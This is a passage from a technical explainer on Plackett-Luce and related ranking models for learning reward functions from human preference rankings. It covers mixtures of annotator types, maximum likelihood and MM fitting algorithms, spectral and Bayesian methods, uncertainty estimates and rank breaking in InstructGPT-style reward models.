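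Fitting δ as a parameter removes the error for pairs, but it doesn't extend neatly to lists, because A may be within δ of B, and B within δ of C, while A is clearly better than C. For lists, one can instead add up the probabilities of all the orders compatible with the tie. "A first, B and C tied" then has probability 0.486 + 0.179 = 0.665, which is A's chance of being picked first. This is the right likelihood if the annotator didn't bother to separate B and C, but if she tried and couldn't, it ignores the evidence that they are close.

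### One reward function for everyone

Suppose half the annotators have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The pooled data don't follow the Plackett-Luce model, even though each person follows it exactly.

Every pairwise comparison in this population is evenly split. The first group prefers A to B with probability 0.731 and the second with probability 0.269, which average to 0.5, and the other pairs also average 0.5. Bradley-Terry therefore fits the comparisons perfectly with three equal rewards. With equal rewards, Plackett-Luce predicts that each option comes first a third of the time, but B comes first only 24.5% of the time and second 51% of the time. B is typically not anyone's favorite but is an acceptable compromise for nearly everybody, and pairwise comparisons can't distinguish it from the two options that divide the population.

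A mixed population could also explain the bus example. If half of the travellers strongly prefer trains and half strongly prefer buses of any color, a second bus takes passengers only from the first bus. Each traveller's choices can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives even though the city's combined choices violate it. An analyst who sees only one choice per person can't distinguish this from correlated noise within each person.

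With three groups, the population may have no consistent order. If three equally large groups assign rewards of 2, 1 and 0 in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 52.7% of the time. No reward function can reproduce this cycle. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) uses such mixtures of Plackett-Luce types to represent a user population, and argues that any single scalar reward misses part of the population's diversity. It proposes having the language model produce k responses and letting each user choose. It proves that the best guaranteed win rate against any model with one response is k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 for two responses.

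The more direct repair is to estimate the groups. An analyst assumes k types, each with its own reward function and share of the population. The probability of a ranking is then the average of the types' Plackett-Luce probabilities, weighted by their shares. But different mixtures can produce identical data. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers, where half the annotators rank them A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. If each observed ranking covers only three of the answers, this population produces the same data as one split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D.

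Li and colleagues adapt an older theorem showing that if lists have at most 2k − 1 answers, some mixtures of k types of people, though not necessarily all, can't be told apart from other mixtures. For example, suppose two types of people rank three answers, and both are indifferent between B and C but differ in how much they like A. Two equal groups who put A first 20% and 60% of the time produce the same distribution over all six rankings as groups of 66.2% and 33.8% who put A first 25% and 69.4% of the time. More data can't distinguish these mixtures. InstructGPT's longest lists have nine answers, so the theorem applies to them only if there are five or more types.

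### Estimating a mixed population

MoPLEx, an estimator for such mixtures, first makes the lists longer. The base language model writes extra answers to each prompt, and the method places them, in no order among themselves, below all the answers that annotators ranked. The likelihood is then the one for top-m feedback. Li and colleagues checked the placement with separately trained ranking models. More than 81% of the extra answers scored below the existing ones, and none reached the top two.

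They also prove that longer lists remove the ambiguity if at least k of the added answers have distinct scores. But the theorem assumes richer data than the method has. The proof uses the probabilities that the added answers come first, and in the training data they never do, because the method puts them at the bottom.

MoPLEx fits the types by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first step calculates the probability that each type produced each ranking. With the two opposed groups above, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.486 in one and 0.024 in the other, so it came from the first with probability 0.95. The second step refits each type's rewards, weighting each ranking by the probability that the type produced it.

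Scoring every answer under every type takes a lot of compute, so MoPLEx runs the full network on only a few anchor answers and estimates the other scores with a linear approximation around them. Li and colleagues report average squared relative errors below 5% on UltraFeedback for models of up to 34 billion parameters. Because these errors are squared, the 4.8% figure for the answers furthest from the anchor corresponds to a typical error of about 22%. The approximation seems to do little harm, since exact scores improved the final accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.6%.

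The experiments used a small model, Qwen-3-0.6B, and two datasets. UltraFeedback contains rankings of four answers to each prompt by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. The researchers treated each criterion as a separate type and kept only prompts where the criteria disagreed. Persona contains pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles.

| Measure | Dataset | MoPLEx | Best alternative tested |
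| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rankings assigned to the right type | UltraFeedback | 70.9% | 27.2% |
| Rankings assigned to the right type | Persona | 57.1% | 19.6% |
| Pairs ordered correctly | UltraFeedback | 75.0% | 63.3% |
| Pairs ordered correctly | Persona | 76.4% | 57.7% |

With four types, random assignment is right about 25% of the time, so the alternatives, all mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, learned almost nothing about the types in UltraFeedback. On synthetic data with three or four types, learning from pairwise comparisons was also no more accurate than guessing, even with 100,000 comparisons.

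Li and colleagues also removed one component at a time. On UltraFeedback, using a single reward function instead of four lowered the share of correctly ordered pairs from 75.0% to 65.5%. Leaving out the generated answers lowered it to 70.7%, and replacing lists with pairs lowered it to 71.6%. Most of the gain therefore comes from modeling several types, and a good part of it remains on lists of four, where the theorem allows ambiguity. On truthfulness, however, MoPLEx did worse than the best single-reward method, ordering 70.5% of pairs correctly compared with 74.5%.

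A mixture has its own drawbacks. The analyst has to choose the number of types in advance. The method infers a person's type from their rankings, so it can't identify the reward function that suits a new user who hasn't ranked anything. Li and colleagues also warn that the method could learn spurious links between preferences and demographic groups.

### Rival models and what they cost

If Thurstone's normal errors are independent, they make the model reversible but change little else, and near-copies remain as much of a problem. Allowing the errors to be correlated solves that problem but requires computing difficult integrals. Statisticians rarely applied Thurstone's model to more than four options before faster sampling methods arrived in 1999.

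The Mallows model gives up rewards altogether. It has a central ranking and a number φ between 0 and 1, and a ranking's probability is proportional to φ^d, where d is its distance from the central ranking. The usual distance is the number of pairs in the wrong order. With the central ranking A, B, C and φ = exp(−1) = 0.368, the Mallows model agrees with the Plackett-Luce example on four of the six orders:

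| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | Worst-first model | Mallows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.576 | 0.486 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.126 | 0.179 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.227 | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.017 | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.066 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

This version of Mallows is reversible, but it doesn't satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. A ranks above C with probability 0.844 when B is in the list, but with probability 0.731 if the same φ applies to a list of just A and C. The model also can't represent A being far ahead of B while B is barely ahead of C. Li and colleagues sketch a version for language models that sorts a network's scores to get the central ranking and lets φ vary with the prompt, so the noise doesn't have to be constant across prompts. The likelihood then depends on the scores only through their order, so a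 small change in one score usually has no effect, and gradient-based training gets little information about how to adjust the scores.

General random utility models keep the rewards and leave the noise distribution open. Alovisetti and colleagues assume only that the errors are independent, identically distributed and log-concave, a class that includes normal, logistic and Gumbel noise, and that their variance is at most some known V. If one item's reward is at least ε higher than another's, it ranks above the other with probability at least

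1/2 + (1/2) × min(2/3, ε/√(6V))

For a reward difference of 1 and noise with the variance of a standard Gumbel, the better item wins with probability at least 0.659, compared with 0.731 when the analyst knows that the noise is Gumbel. This guarantee is enough to recover the order of the items, except for pairs whose rewards differ by less than ε. It isn't enough to recover the rewards, because a win rate of 73% corresponds to different reward gaps under different noise. The order may be enough for someone who only wants a leaderboard, but reinforcement learning needs the rewards.

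A neural network can go further and learn the whole distribution of rankings. *Generalized Engression Models* (Shen, Guo and Bach, 2026) feeds a network the known features together with random noise, sorts its output scores, and trains it until its simulated rankings resemble the real ones. This allows errors of any shape and any correlation, but the model no longer has a closed-form likelihood or a single reward per item.

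Shen and colleagues compared this model with Plackett-Luce on simulated rankings of four items. They ran 50 repetitions each with 500, 2,000 and 10,000 rankings. The true rewards were nonlinear functions of five features, and the Plackett-Luce model approximated them with linear functions. Two of the items were twins, whose rewards differed by only 0.1. In the independent setting, every error was a separate Gumbel draw, as Plackett-Luce assumes. In the coupled setting, the twins shared an error 80% of the time. This raised the better twin's chance of ranking above the other from 0.53 to 0.91 and left every other pairwise probability unchanged.

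With independent noise, Plackett-Luce did better at 500 rankings because its assumption about the noise was correct. The two models were close at 2,000, and the flexible model led on all four measures of fit at 10,000. That lead is weak evidence against Plackett-Luce as reward modelers use it, because linear rewards limited the baseline. A version with spline curves did worse at small sample sizes and at most marginally better at larger ones, but Shen and colleagues didn't report a Plackett-Luce model with neural-network rewards.

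With coupled noise, Plackett-Luce stayed far from the truth at every sample size, and the flexible model did best on all four measures from 2,000 rankings onward. Better rewards couldn't have fixed this, because the twins' record against each other requires a reward difference of 2.27 in units of standard Gumbel noise, while their records against the other two items require a difference of 0.13.

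## Fitting the model by maximum likelihood

The log-likelihoods of independent rankings add up, so we can start with a single list. Written as a loss to minimise, a ranking σ of K options contributes

L = ∑ₖ [log(exp r(σ(k)) + … + exp r(σ(K))) − r(σ(k))], with k running from 1 to K − 1

The loss for a ranking is the negative logarithm of its probability under the Plackett-Luce model. If items A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.486, so its loss is 0.721.

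### The gradient: predictions against picks

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to r(i) is exp r(i) divided by the sum, which is the predicted probability of picking i at that stage. The other term contributes −1 if the annotator picked i and 0 if she didn't. At each stage where i was available, the derivative of the loss is therefore the predicted probability minus the observed choice:

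| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pick, predicted | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| First pick, observed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second pick, predicted | | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Second pick, observed | | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.335 | −0.024 | +0.359 |

A step against the gradient raises A's reward and lowers C's. B's reward hardly changes, because the annotator's choice of A over B lowers it and the later choice of B over C raises it by almost the same amount.

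Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, interpret a gradient of zero as a matching rule. In a complete ranking, the annotator picks every item exactly once, counting the automatic last pick. So at the maximum likelihood estimate, an item's predicted probabilities of being picked, summed over the stages where it was available, must average 1 across the rankings that include it. In the example, these sums are 0.665 for A, 0.976 for B and 1.359 for C, so raising A's reward and lowering C's would fit this one ranking better.

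With a linear reward, applying the chain rule to the same differences gives the gradient for θ. Each stage contributes the average of the available options' feature vectors, weighted by the options' predicted probabilities, minus the feature vector of the option the annotator picked.

### Convex for linear rewards, not for networks

Differentiating once more gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a linear reward it is

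H = ∑ₖ Covₖ(φ)

where Covₖ(φ) is the covariance matrix of the features when we draw an option at random from those left at stage k, using the predicted probabilities. Suppose there is a single feature, with values 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, and θ = 2. The feature's variance is 0.106 at the first pick and 0.049 at the second, so the ranking A, B, C contributes a curvature of 0.155.

The loss's curvature in any direction v is the sum of the variances of v·φ over the stages. Variances can't be negative, so the loss is convex in θ, and any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. The minimum is unique if the options within the lists differ in every direction of feature space. But the curvature becomes very small when reward differences are large, which weakens many theoretical guarantees for learning.

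The loss is convex in the rewards r when each item has its own free reward, but it is not convex in the weights w = exp(r). Hunter therefore switches to log-weights to prove that the maximum is unique.

Convexity also fails for neural networks. Let the reward be r = u·v·φ, a tiny network with adjustable numbers u and v and the same single feature. With u = v = √2, the rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Changing the signs of both u and v leaves the rewards the same, so both settings have a loss of 0.721. Halfway between them, u and v are 0, all three rewards are equal, and the loss is log 6, or 1.79. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Training a network may therefore stop at a point that isn't the global minimum.

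### When a finite estimate exists

A convex loss may have no minimum, because it can keep falling as the rewards go to infinity. When each item has its own free reward parameter, Hunter gives the exact condition for a finite estimate, taken from a 1957 paper by Lester Ford. However the items are split into two nonempty groups, each group must contain an item that beats some item in the other at least once. One item beats another if it ranks higher in a list. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other.

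If the two groups meet but one always wins, adding any positive constant to every reward in the winning group makes each of its wins over the other group more probable and changes nothing else. The likelihood keeps rising as the constant grows, so it never reaches a maximum. This is why Hunter had to exclude the four NASCAR drivers who always came last. If the two groups never meet, adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't affect the likelihood, so infinitely many estimates fit equally well.

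Winner-only feedback makes the condition harder to satisfy. An item that always finishes second never wins, so its estimated reward is minus infinity.

Language-model data routinely break Ford's condition, because a prompt often has only one ranking. If the annotator ranks A above B above C once, A has no losses and C has no wins. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give a loss of 0.721, rewards of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.270, and rewards of 10, 5 and 0 give 0.013. The loss keeps falling as the rewards spread further apart in this order, so the ranking puts no upper limit on their differences.

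Sharing a linear reward across prompts helps keep the estimate of θ finite, since a high reward for one kind of answer may worsen the fit to a ranking elsewhere. But if some θ puts every list in exactly its observed order, a condition statisticians call separation, doubling θ improves the fit to every list. Separation becomes more likely with more features, and a large enough network can usually reproduce all of its training rankings.

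### What regularisation does

*AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) fits Plackett-Luce weights to recommendations by AI models, with separate weights for each persona-model pair. It notes that concavity of the log-likelihood doesn't guarantee a finite maximum, and uses ridge regularisation to avoid this problem. In its simplest form, ridge regularisation adds (λ/2) ∑ r(i)² to the loss, which penalises large positive or negative rewards.

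With the single ranking A, B, C and λ = 0.1, the ridge estimates are 1.73, 0.01 and −1.74. With λ = 0.01, they are 3.39, 0.00 and −3.39. The annotator's ranking determines the order of the estimates. The gap between A and C is about 3.5 with the larger λ and 6.8 with the smaller, so its size depends almost entirely on the analyst's choice of λ, which can be made by checking predictions on held-out rankings. The norm bound B on θ also guarantees a finite estimate.

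Another approach is to add imaginary data. In *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons*, Yeung, Kaiser and Radicchi (2025) multiply the likelihood by w/(1 + w)² for every item of weight w. This is the probability that the item wins one comparison and loses another against an imaginary opponent of weight 1. Since every real item has beaten the opponent and lost to it, chains of wins connect all the items and Ford's condition always holds. Hunter suggested giving each item a tiny fraction of a win against every other item, though he didn't know how this would affect the estimates.

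### Hunter's minorise-maximise algorithm

Setting the gradient to zero gives equations with no closed-form solution, because the equation for each weight has the other weights in its denominators. Hunter's algorithm repeatedly replaces the log-likelihood with a function that is easy to maximise, and maximises that function.

Let S be the total weight available at some stage and S₀ its value under the current weights. The logarithm is concave, so it lies below its tangent line, and

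−log S ≥ 1 − log S₀ − S/S₀

with equality when S = S₀. Replacing −log S by the right-hand side at every stage gives a function that touches the log-likelihood at the current weights and is never above it. Any change that increases this function therefore increases the log-likelihood by at least as much.

The replacement separates the weights. Apart from constants, item i now contributes m(i) log w(i) − w(i)·D(i), where m(i) is the number of lists in which i isn't last, and D(i) is the sum of 1/S₀ over all the stages where i was available. The maximum is at

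new w(i) = m(i) / D(i)

Suppose the rankings are ABC, ABC, BCA and CAB, and every weight starts at 1. The weights of the available items add up to 3 at each first pick and 2 at each second pick. A is available at all four first picks and at two second picks, so D(A) = 4/3 + 2/2 = 7/3.

| Item | Lists where it isn't last, m | D | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 7/3 | 1.286 |
| B | 3 | 17/6 | 1.059 |
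| C | 2 | 17/6 | 0.706 |

Only the ratios of the weights matter, so rescaling them is optional. This step lowers the total loss from 7.167 to 6.909, close to the minimum of 6.904. A's reward is now 0.60 above C's. That difference grows to 0.68 after another step and converges to 0.70, while B's reward converges to 0.43 above C's.

In *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, Caron and Doucet (2010) explain the update through the model's race version. When the items still running have total weight S, the next arrival takes 1/S time units on average. D(i) is then the expected time that item i spent in the race before each list's last arrival. The update divides item i's number of arrivals by that time, which is the usual way to estimate a rate.

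Csiszár (2012), in *EM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, derives a variant that also counts the last arrival in each race. This variant converges to the same limit, but its first step on the four rankings puts A only 0.37 above C. Caron and Doucet explain that such differences arise because an algorithm converges faster when it has less unobserved information to fill in.

Each step of Hunter's algorithm takes one pass through the data and no matrix calculations. The standard alternative, Newton's method, uses the Hessian to take larger steps, but has to invert a matrix with a row for every free reward. On the NASCAR data, Hunter's algorithm took 26 steps and 0.22 million arithmetic operations, while inverting a single matrix for Newton's method took 1.13 million. Some Newton steps also lowered the likelihood, even though the log-likelihood is strictly concave, so Hunter had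 to replace those steps with his own update. The combined method took 14.45 million operations. He considers 26 steps surprisingly few for his algorithm, since algorithms of this kind often need several hundred.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies Hunter's update to language models' right and wrong answers. Each question splits the models into those that solved it and those that didn't, with no order within either group. The implementation counts pairwise wins and runs the update on the counts, which makes its "Plackett-Luce" option equivalent to Bradley-Terry.

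### How fast it converges

*Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2019) proves that the algorithm converges linearly, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. In the four-ranking example, each step removes about four fifths of the remaining error. Ordinary gradient descent has the same rate up to a constant.

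The factor depends on which items appear together. Vojnovic and colleagues bound the number of steps by a multiple of d(M)/a(M), where M records how often each pair of items appears together. d(M) is the largest total of these counts for any item, and a(M) is the algebraic connectivity, which measures how hard it is to split the network of pairs into separate parts. With 100 items, the ratio is 0.99 if every pair appears together equally often. If the items form a chain in which each appears only with its neighbours, the ratio is about 2,000, because a correction at one end has to pass through every item to reach the other.

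Adding a weak prior can make the algorithm much slower. Only the prior affects the common scale of the weights, and a weak prior changes it only slightly at each step. Vojnovic and colleagues fix this by rescaling the weights after every step, in a way that never lowers the objective. With this change, the algorithm is at worst about as slow as fitting without a prior.

### Spectral methods

Lucas Maystre and Matthias Grossglauser found another way to solve the same equations, which *Spectral Survival Analysis* (2025) derives for data in which each observation is a winner from a set. A full ranking becomes a series of such observations, one per stage. Multiplying the gradient for item i by its weight and setting the result to zero gives a balance:

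∑ (others' weight)/S, over the stages where i was picked = ∑ w(i)/S, over the stages where i was passed over

The equation can be read as describing a walker who moves at random between items. Each time the annotator picks one item over others, the walker's rate of moving from each of the others to the picked item increases by 1/S. The left side of the equation is the flow into i, and the right side is the flow out. The weights that balance these flows are the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, which is the long-run share of time the walker spends at each item.

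The rates depend on the unknown weights through S. In the four-ranking example with equal starting weights, two first picks and one second pick give a rate of 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6 from B to A. Solving for the stationary distribution puts A's reward 0.63 above C's and B's 0.27 above C's. Recalculating the rates with these weights and solving again gives 0.73 and 0.44. Further rounds converge to the maximum likelihood values of 0.70 and 0.43, though the first round may be close enough when time is short.

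A round takes more computation than one of Hunter's steps because it requires computing a stationary distribution over all N items. Vojnovic and colleagues report that spectral methods can converge faster in practice but are hard to combine with a prior. *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023) uses a weighted spectral method to refit the rewards of each type in a mixed population.

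The update of Yeung and colleagues amounts to solving the balance equation for one item at a time, using the latest weights for the others. Each step takes only slightly more computation than Hunter's. The update extends a rearrangement that Mark Newman found for paired comparisons, which typically sped up fitting by a factor of 3 to 100, depending on the data.

### Bayesian inference for sparse data

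When each item appears in only a few lists, maximum likelihood tends to overfit. Csiszár cites a finding by Guiver and Snelson that this happens with Plackett-Luce models, which led them to a Bayesian approach. Caron and Doucet give each weight a Gamma prior, which has a shape a and a rate b. Hunter's update then becomes

new w(i) = (a − 1 + m(i)) / (b + D(i))

With a = 1 and b = 0, this is the original update. With a above 1, no weight can fall to zero, even for an item that always comes last. The estimated ratios are the same as if each item had also won a − 1 imaginary contests against all the others. For the single ranking A, B, C and a = 2, the most probable weights are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. The rate b affects only the common scale of the weights.

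The most probable weights don't show how uncertain they are, so Caron and Doucet use a Gibbs sampler, which alternates between two random draws. Given the current weights, it draws a waiting time for every stage from an exponential distribution with rate S. Given the waiting times, it draws each weight from a Gamma distribution with shape a + m(i) and rate b plus the total time the item spent in the race. After many rounds, the sampled weights follow the posterior distribution, which describes what is known about the weights after seeing the data.

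For a list of three, we can compute the posterior exactly. With a = 1, all divisions of the total weight among A, B and C are equally probable before we see any rankings. After the single ranking A, B, C, the chance that A comes first in another ranking has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a 90% interval from 0.14 to 0.86. B's true weight exceeds C's with probability 0.75. These results are much more sensible than the infinite differences that maximum likelihood gives, but with so little data they depend heavily on the prior.

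### Networks and streams of data

The algorithms for free weights don't carry over to a neural network, since changing one answer's reward also changes others. Engineers use stochastic gradient descent instead. The network scores every answer in a small random batch of lists, and the loss gives a gradient for each score, such as −0.335, −0.024 and +0.359 for a list of three answers. Backpropagation multiplies these by the derivatives of the scores with respect to the network's parameters, and the optimizer adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

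The Plackett-Luce part takes very little computation, because a running sum from the bottom of the list gives all the denominators. Most of the computation goes into running the network once per answer. Li and colleagues count km runs at each iteration for k types of annotator and m answers. Standard stochastic gradient descent also converges more slowly than linearly, and the fitting problem is not convex for networks, so there is no general guarantee of finding the best fit.

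When rewards are linear and rankings arrive one at a time, refitting by maximum likelihood after each ranking means going through all the past data again, so the computation per round grows with the number of rounds. Lee and colleagues instead use online mirror descent, which keeps the computation per round constant. The method stores only the current estimate θ and a d × d matrix H, the sum of past curvatures plus a small multiple of the identity.

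For each pick in a new ranking, the algorithm calculates the gradient g and the new curvature at the current estimate. It adds the curvature, multiplied by a step size η, to H, and calls the result H̃. Then it moves to

θ − η H̃⁻¹ g

and, if this vector is longer than B, projects it back to length B. The matrix makes the steps small in directions where past rankings have already given a lot of information and large in the others.

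Lee and colleagues give the computation per ranking as order K²d³ and the storage as order d², and neither grows with the number of rankings already processed. Both are small for a few dozen features. But if φ is a language model's internal state with 4,096 entries, H has almost 17 million entries and d³ is about 69 billion. The final estimate also isn't exactly the maximum likelihood estimate, because the algorithm uses each ranking only once, with the value θ had at the time.

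### Uncertainty about the scores

In large samples, the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true rewards, and the inverse of the Hessian approximates its covariance matrix. For the four rankings, with C's reward fixed at 0, A's estimated reward is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.99, and B's is 0.43 with a standard error of 0.94. With 400 rankings in the same proportions, the estimates would be the same and the standard errors would be a tenth as large.

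With a linear reward, the standard error of the estimated difference in reward between two answers is √(xᵀH⁻¹x), where x is the difference between their feature vectors. In the one-feature example with θ = 2, the estimate of θ from 100 rankings of A, B and C has a standard error of about 0.24.

Hunter warns against interpreting these standard errors as true standard deviations. An item has a positive probability of winning or losing all its contests, which makes its estimate infinite, so the estimate has no finite standard deviation. The same problem affects the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new datasets from the fitted model and refits each one, because some of the simulated datasets will violate Ford's condition.

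Standard errors also depend on which item's reward is set to 0. In Hunter's NASCAR results, drivers with 36 races have standard errors of about 1.05, compared with about 1.5 for drivers with one race, although 36 times the data would normally make the standard error six times smaller. The gap is smaller partly because Hunter set A. Cameron's reward to 0, and Cameron entered only one race, so every standard error includes the uncertainty about Cameron. To compare two regular drivers, an analyst needs the standard error of the difference between their rewards, which Hunter's table doesn't give.

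The usual large-sample theory assumes a fixed number of parameters, but this model gains a parameter with every item added to the catalogue. Han and Xu proved that the estimates are still asymptotically normal as the number of items N grows, for lists of varying length and for complete or top-m rankings. They assume bounded rewards, bounded list lengths and enough lists per item. If all the items appear about equally often, the number of lists per item has to grow faster than (log N)⁸. This expression is about 5 million for N = 1,000, but it is a growth rate used in a proof, not a guide to the sample size needed in practice. Convergence of all the estimates to the true values is a weaker result, and it only requires the number of lists per item to grow slightly faster than (log N)³, which is about 330 for the same N.

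Normality also requires that some items not appear far more often than others. An item's estimate depends on its opponents' estimates, and if those are much less precise, their errors can bias the item's estimate by more than its own standard error.

Han and Xu calculate the inverse variance for an item by summing the expected value of p(1 − p) over the item's lists and stages, where p is the chance of picking the item. For a complete ranking of 14 horses, computing this expectation means summing over 14!, or about 87 billion, orders, so they didn't use complete rankings in their analysis of horse races. Hunter avoids this sum by taking the curvature at the observed orders. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) develops a parallel theory for spectral estimates. Han and Xu say it is the only other work they know of that allows such irregular comparison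 data.

These standard errors don't account for the model being wrong. For example, if the annotators fall into two groups with opposite tastes, more data narrows the confidence intervals around rewards that describe neither group.

### Uncertainty about the ranks

Leaderboards usually show ranks, and a small error in the scores can change an item's rank by several places. One approach is to test the difference between every pair of items, correcting for the number of tests. An item's best possible rank is then one more than the number of items that are significantly better, and its worst possible rank is N minus the number that are significantly worse. With the four rankings, no difference is significant, so every item could have any rank from 1 to 3. With 400 rankings in the same proportions, even the smallest difference, 0.27 between A and B, is almost three times its standard error, and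 each item has only one possible rank.

Any error in the normal approximation carries over to this method. Chandra and Xie (2025) explain in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* that resampling the observed ranks doesn't solve the problem. Ranks are whole numbers that jump when two scores cross, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply to them, and the ordinary bootstrap can fail when scores are nearly tied.

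Chandra and Xie's method builds a confidence set for the true ranks by simulating the random errors behind the observed rankings instead of resampling the data. If we knew the real errors, we could recover the true scores and therefore the true ranks. We know only their distribution under the Plackett-Luce model, so the method draws many artificial sets of errors and works out, for each, which ranks would be consistent with the data if those errors were the real ones. It discards orders that reverse too many pairs compared with the order in the data, and builds the confidence set from the rest. This set contains the true ranks with at least the stated probability at any sample size, even when scores are very close together.

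## Breaking a ranking into pairs

Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's rankings into pairs and trained the reward model as if every pair were a separate judgement. Statisticians call this rank breaking. The comparisons from one ranking aren't independent, but the method can often still recover the true rewards, depending on which pairs the analyst keeps.

Full rank breaking keeps all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The sky ranking C, A, D, B gives six comparisons: C beats A, D and B, A beats D and B, and D beats B. The loss for the ranking is

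L = −∑ log σ(r(i) − r(j)), over all pairs in which the annotator ranked i above j

Hajek and colleagues also analyse a more cautious method, independence-preserving breaking, which keeps only pairs that have no item in common. A list of four answers gives two comparisons, for example C against B and A against D, and a list of nine gives four, with one answer left over. The analyst must choose the pairs without looking at the ranking, for instance at random. In the race version of the model, C against B depends only on the arrival times of C and B, and A against D only on those of A and D, so the comparisons are independent and the Bradley-Terry likelihood is exactly right. However, the method discards most of the ranking.

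### How InstructGPT used its pairs

In a list of nine, each answer appears in eight of the 36 comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from all the lists into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each answer could contribute to eight separate gradient updates, and the model tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once.

They solved the problem by keeping all the comparisons from a list in one batch element, so that all 36 comparisons from a list of nine answers contribute to the same update. The network then has to score each answer only once, which takes nine runs instead of at least one for every comparison. The reward model no longer overfitted, and its accuracy and log loss on held-out data were much better.

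Ouyang and colleagues also divided each list's loss by its number of pairs, which gives a list of nine answers the same influence as a list of four. Hajek and colleagues divided by a multiple of K − 1, which makes a list's influence proportional to its length. If the Plackett-Luce model holds, both weightings converge to the true rewards, but giving every list equal influence wastes some of the information in the longer lists. When all the answers are equally good, the most efficient weighting gives a list of nine three times the influence of a list of four.

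### Why dependent pairs can give the right rewards

The pairs from one ranking depend on each other. If A beat B and B beat C, then A must have beaten C. The third comparison adds nothing to the other two, but the loss still counts it as new evidence.

Breaking a ranking into pairs doesn't bias the rewards. The derivative of the pair loss with respect to r(i) is a sum over the other items j, where each term is the predicted probability that i beats j, minus 1 if i did beat j and 0 if it didn't. Under the Plackett-Luce model, i ranks above j in a longer list with probability σ(r(i) − r(j)), as if the two had been compared alone. At the true rewards, each term therefore averages zero over many rankings, and so does their sum, even though the terms are dependent. The loss is convex in the rewards, so the true rewards minimise its average value, and the estimate converges to them as the rankings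 accumulate.

On a single ranking, the two losses pull in slightly different directions. For the ranking A, B, C at rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the gradients are:

| Gradient of the loss | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full likelihood | −0.335 | −0.024 | +0.359 |
| All three pairs | −0.388 | 0 | +0.388 |

The pair loss pushes A's reward up with weight 0.269 for beating B and 0.119 for beating C, which are the model's probabilities of the opposite results. It pushes B's reward up with weight 0.269 for beating C and down with the same weight for losing to A. Unlike the full likelihood, the pair loss treats the top and bottom of the list symmetrically. The gradients of both average to zero over all six rankings when each ranking appears as often as the model predicts.

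The dependence does affect the precision of the estimates. For K equally good answers, the K(K − 1)/2 pairs from a list carry as much information as 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) independent comparisons. A list of four therefore counts as 3.6 independent comparisons instead of 6, and a list of nine as 10.8 instead of 36. Treating all 36 pairs as independent makes the standard errors 45% too small.

The correct covariance matrix, which Zhu and colleagues work out for linear rewards, is

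V = Σ⁻¹ E[GGᵀ] Σ⁻¹

divided by the number of rankings n. Σ is the expected curvature of one list's pair loss, and G is the gradient from one whole list at the true parameter. If the pairs were independent, E[GGᵀ] would equal Σ and the formula would reduce to Σ⁻¹. To estimate E[GGᵀ], the analyst has to know which comparisons came from the same list.

### When only the worst item is reported

The argument for full breaking requires that every pair enters the data, whatever the outcome. Suppose instead that an annotator reports only the worst of A, B and C, whose true rewards are still 2, 1 and 0. She names C with probability 0.702, B with probability 0.245 and A with probability 0.053. When she names C, an engineer records two true results, that A beat C and that B beat C.

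But the data now contain a comparison between A and B only when one of them is the worst, and the other is recorded as the winner. The ratio of A's wins to B's is 0.2447/0.0534, or 4.58, so the Bradley-Terry estimate of the reward difference is log 4.58 = 1.52 instead of 1. More reports only bring the estimate closer to 1.52.

The engineer would have trouble noticing the mistake because the Bradley-Terry model fits these records perfectly. The estimated differences are 1.52 between A and B, 1.05 between B and C, and 2.58 between A and C, and the first two add up to the third, apart from rounding. The estimates are the rewards of an annotator who discards the worst answer first, with Gumbel noise flipped so that its long tail is on the left.

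Reports of the best item don't have this problem, because the odds of picking one available item over another always equal the ratio of their weights. The odds of one item coming last rather than another don't follow such a rule.

### Which pairs an analyst can keep

In *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) give the exact condition for complete rankings. They describe a breaking by the places it compares, such as first against second, and call it consistent if the recorded wins between any two items have the same odds as a direct comparison. A position-k breaking compares the item in place k with every item below it. Under Plackett-Luce, a breaking is consistent if and only if it consists entirely of position-k breakings, so a consistent breaking that compares place k with any lower place must compare it with all of them.

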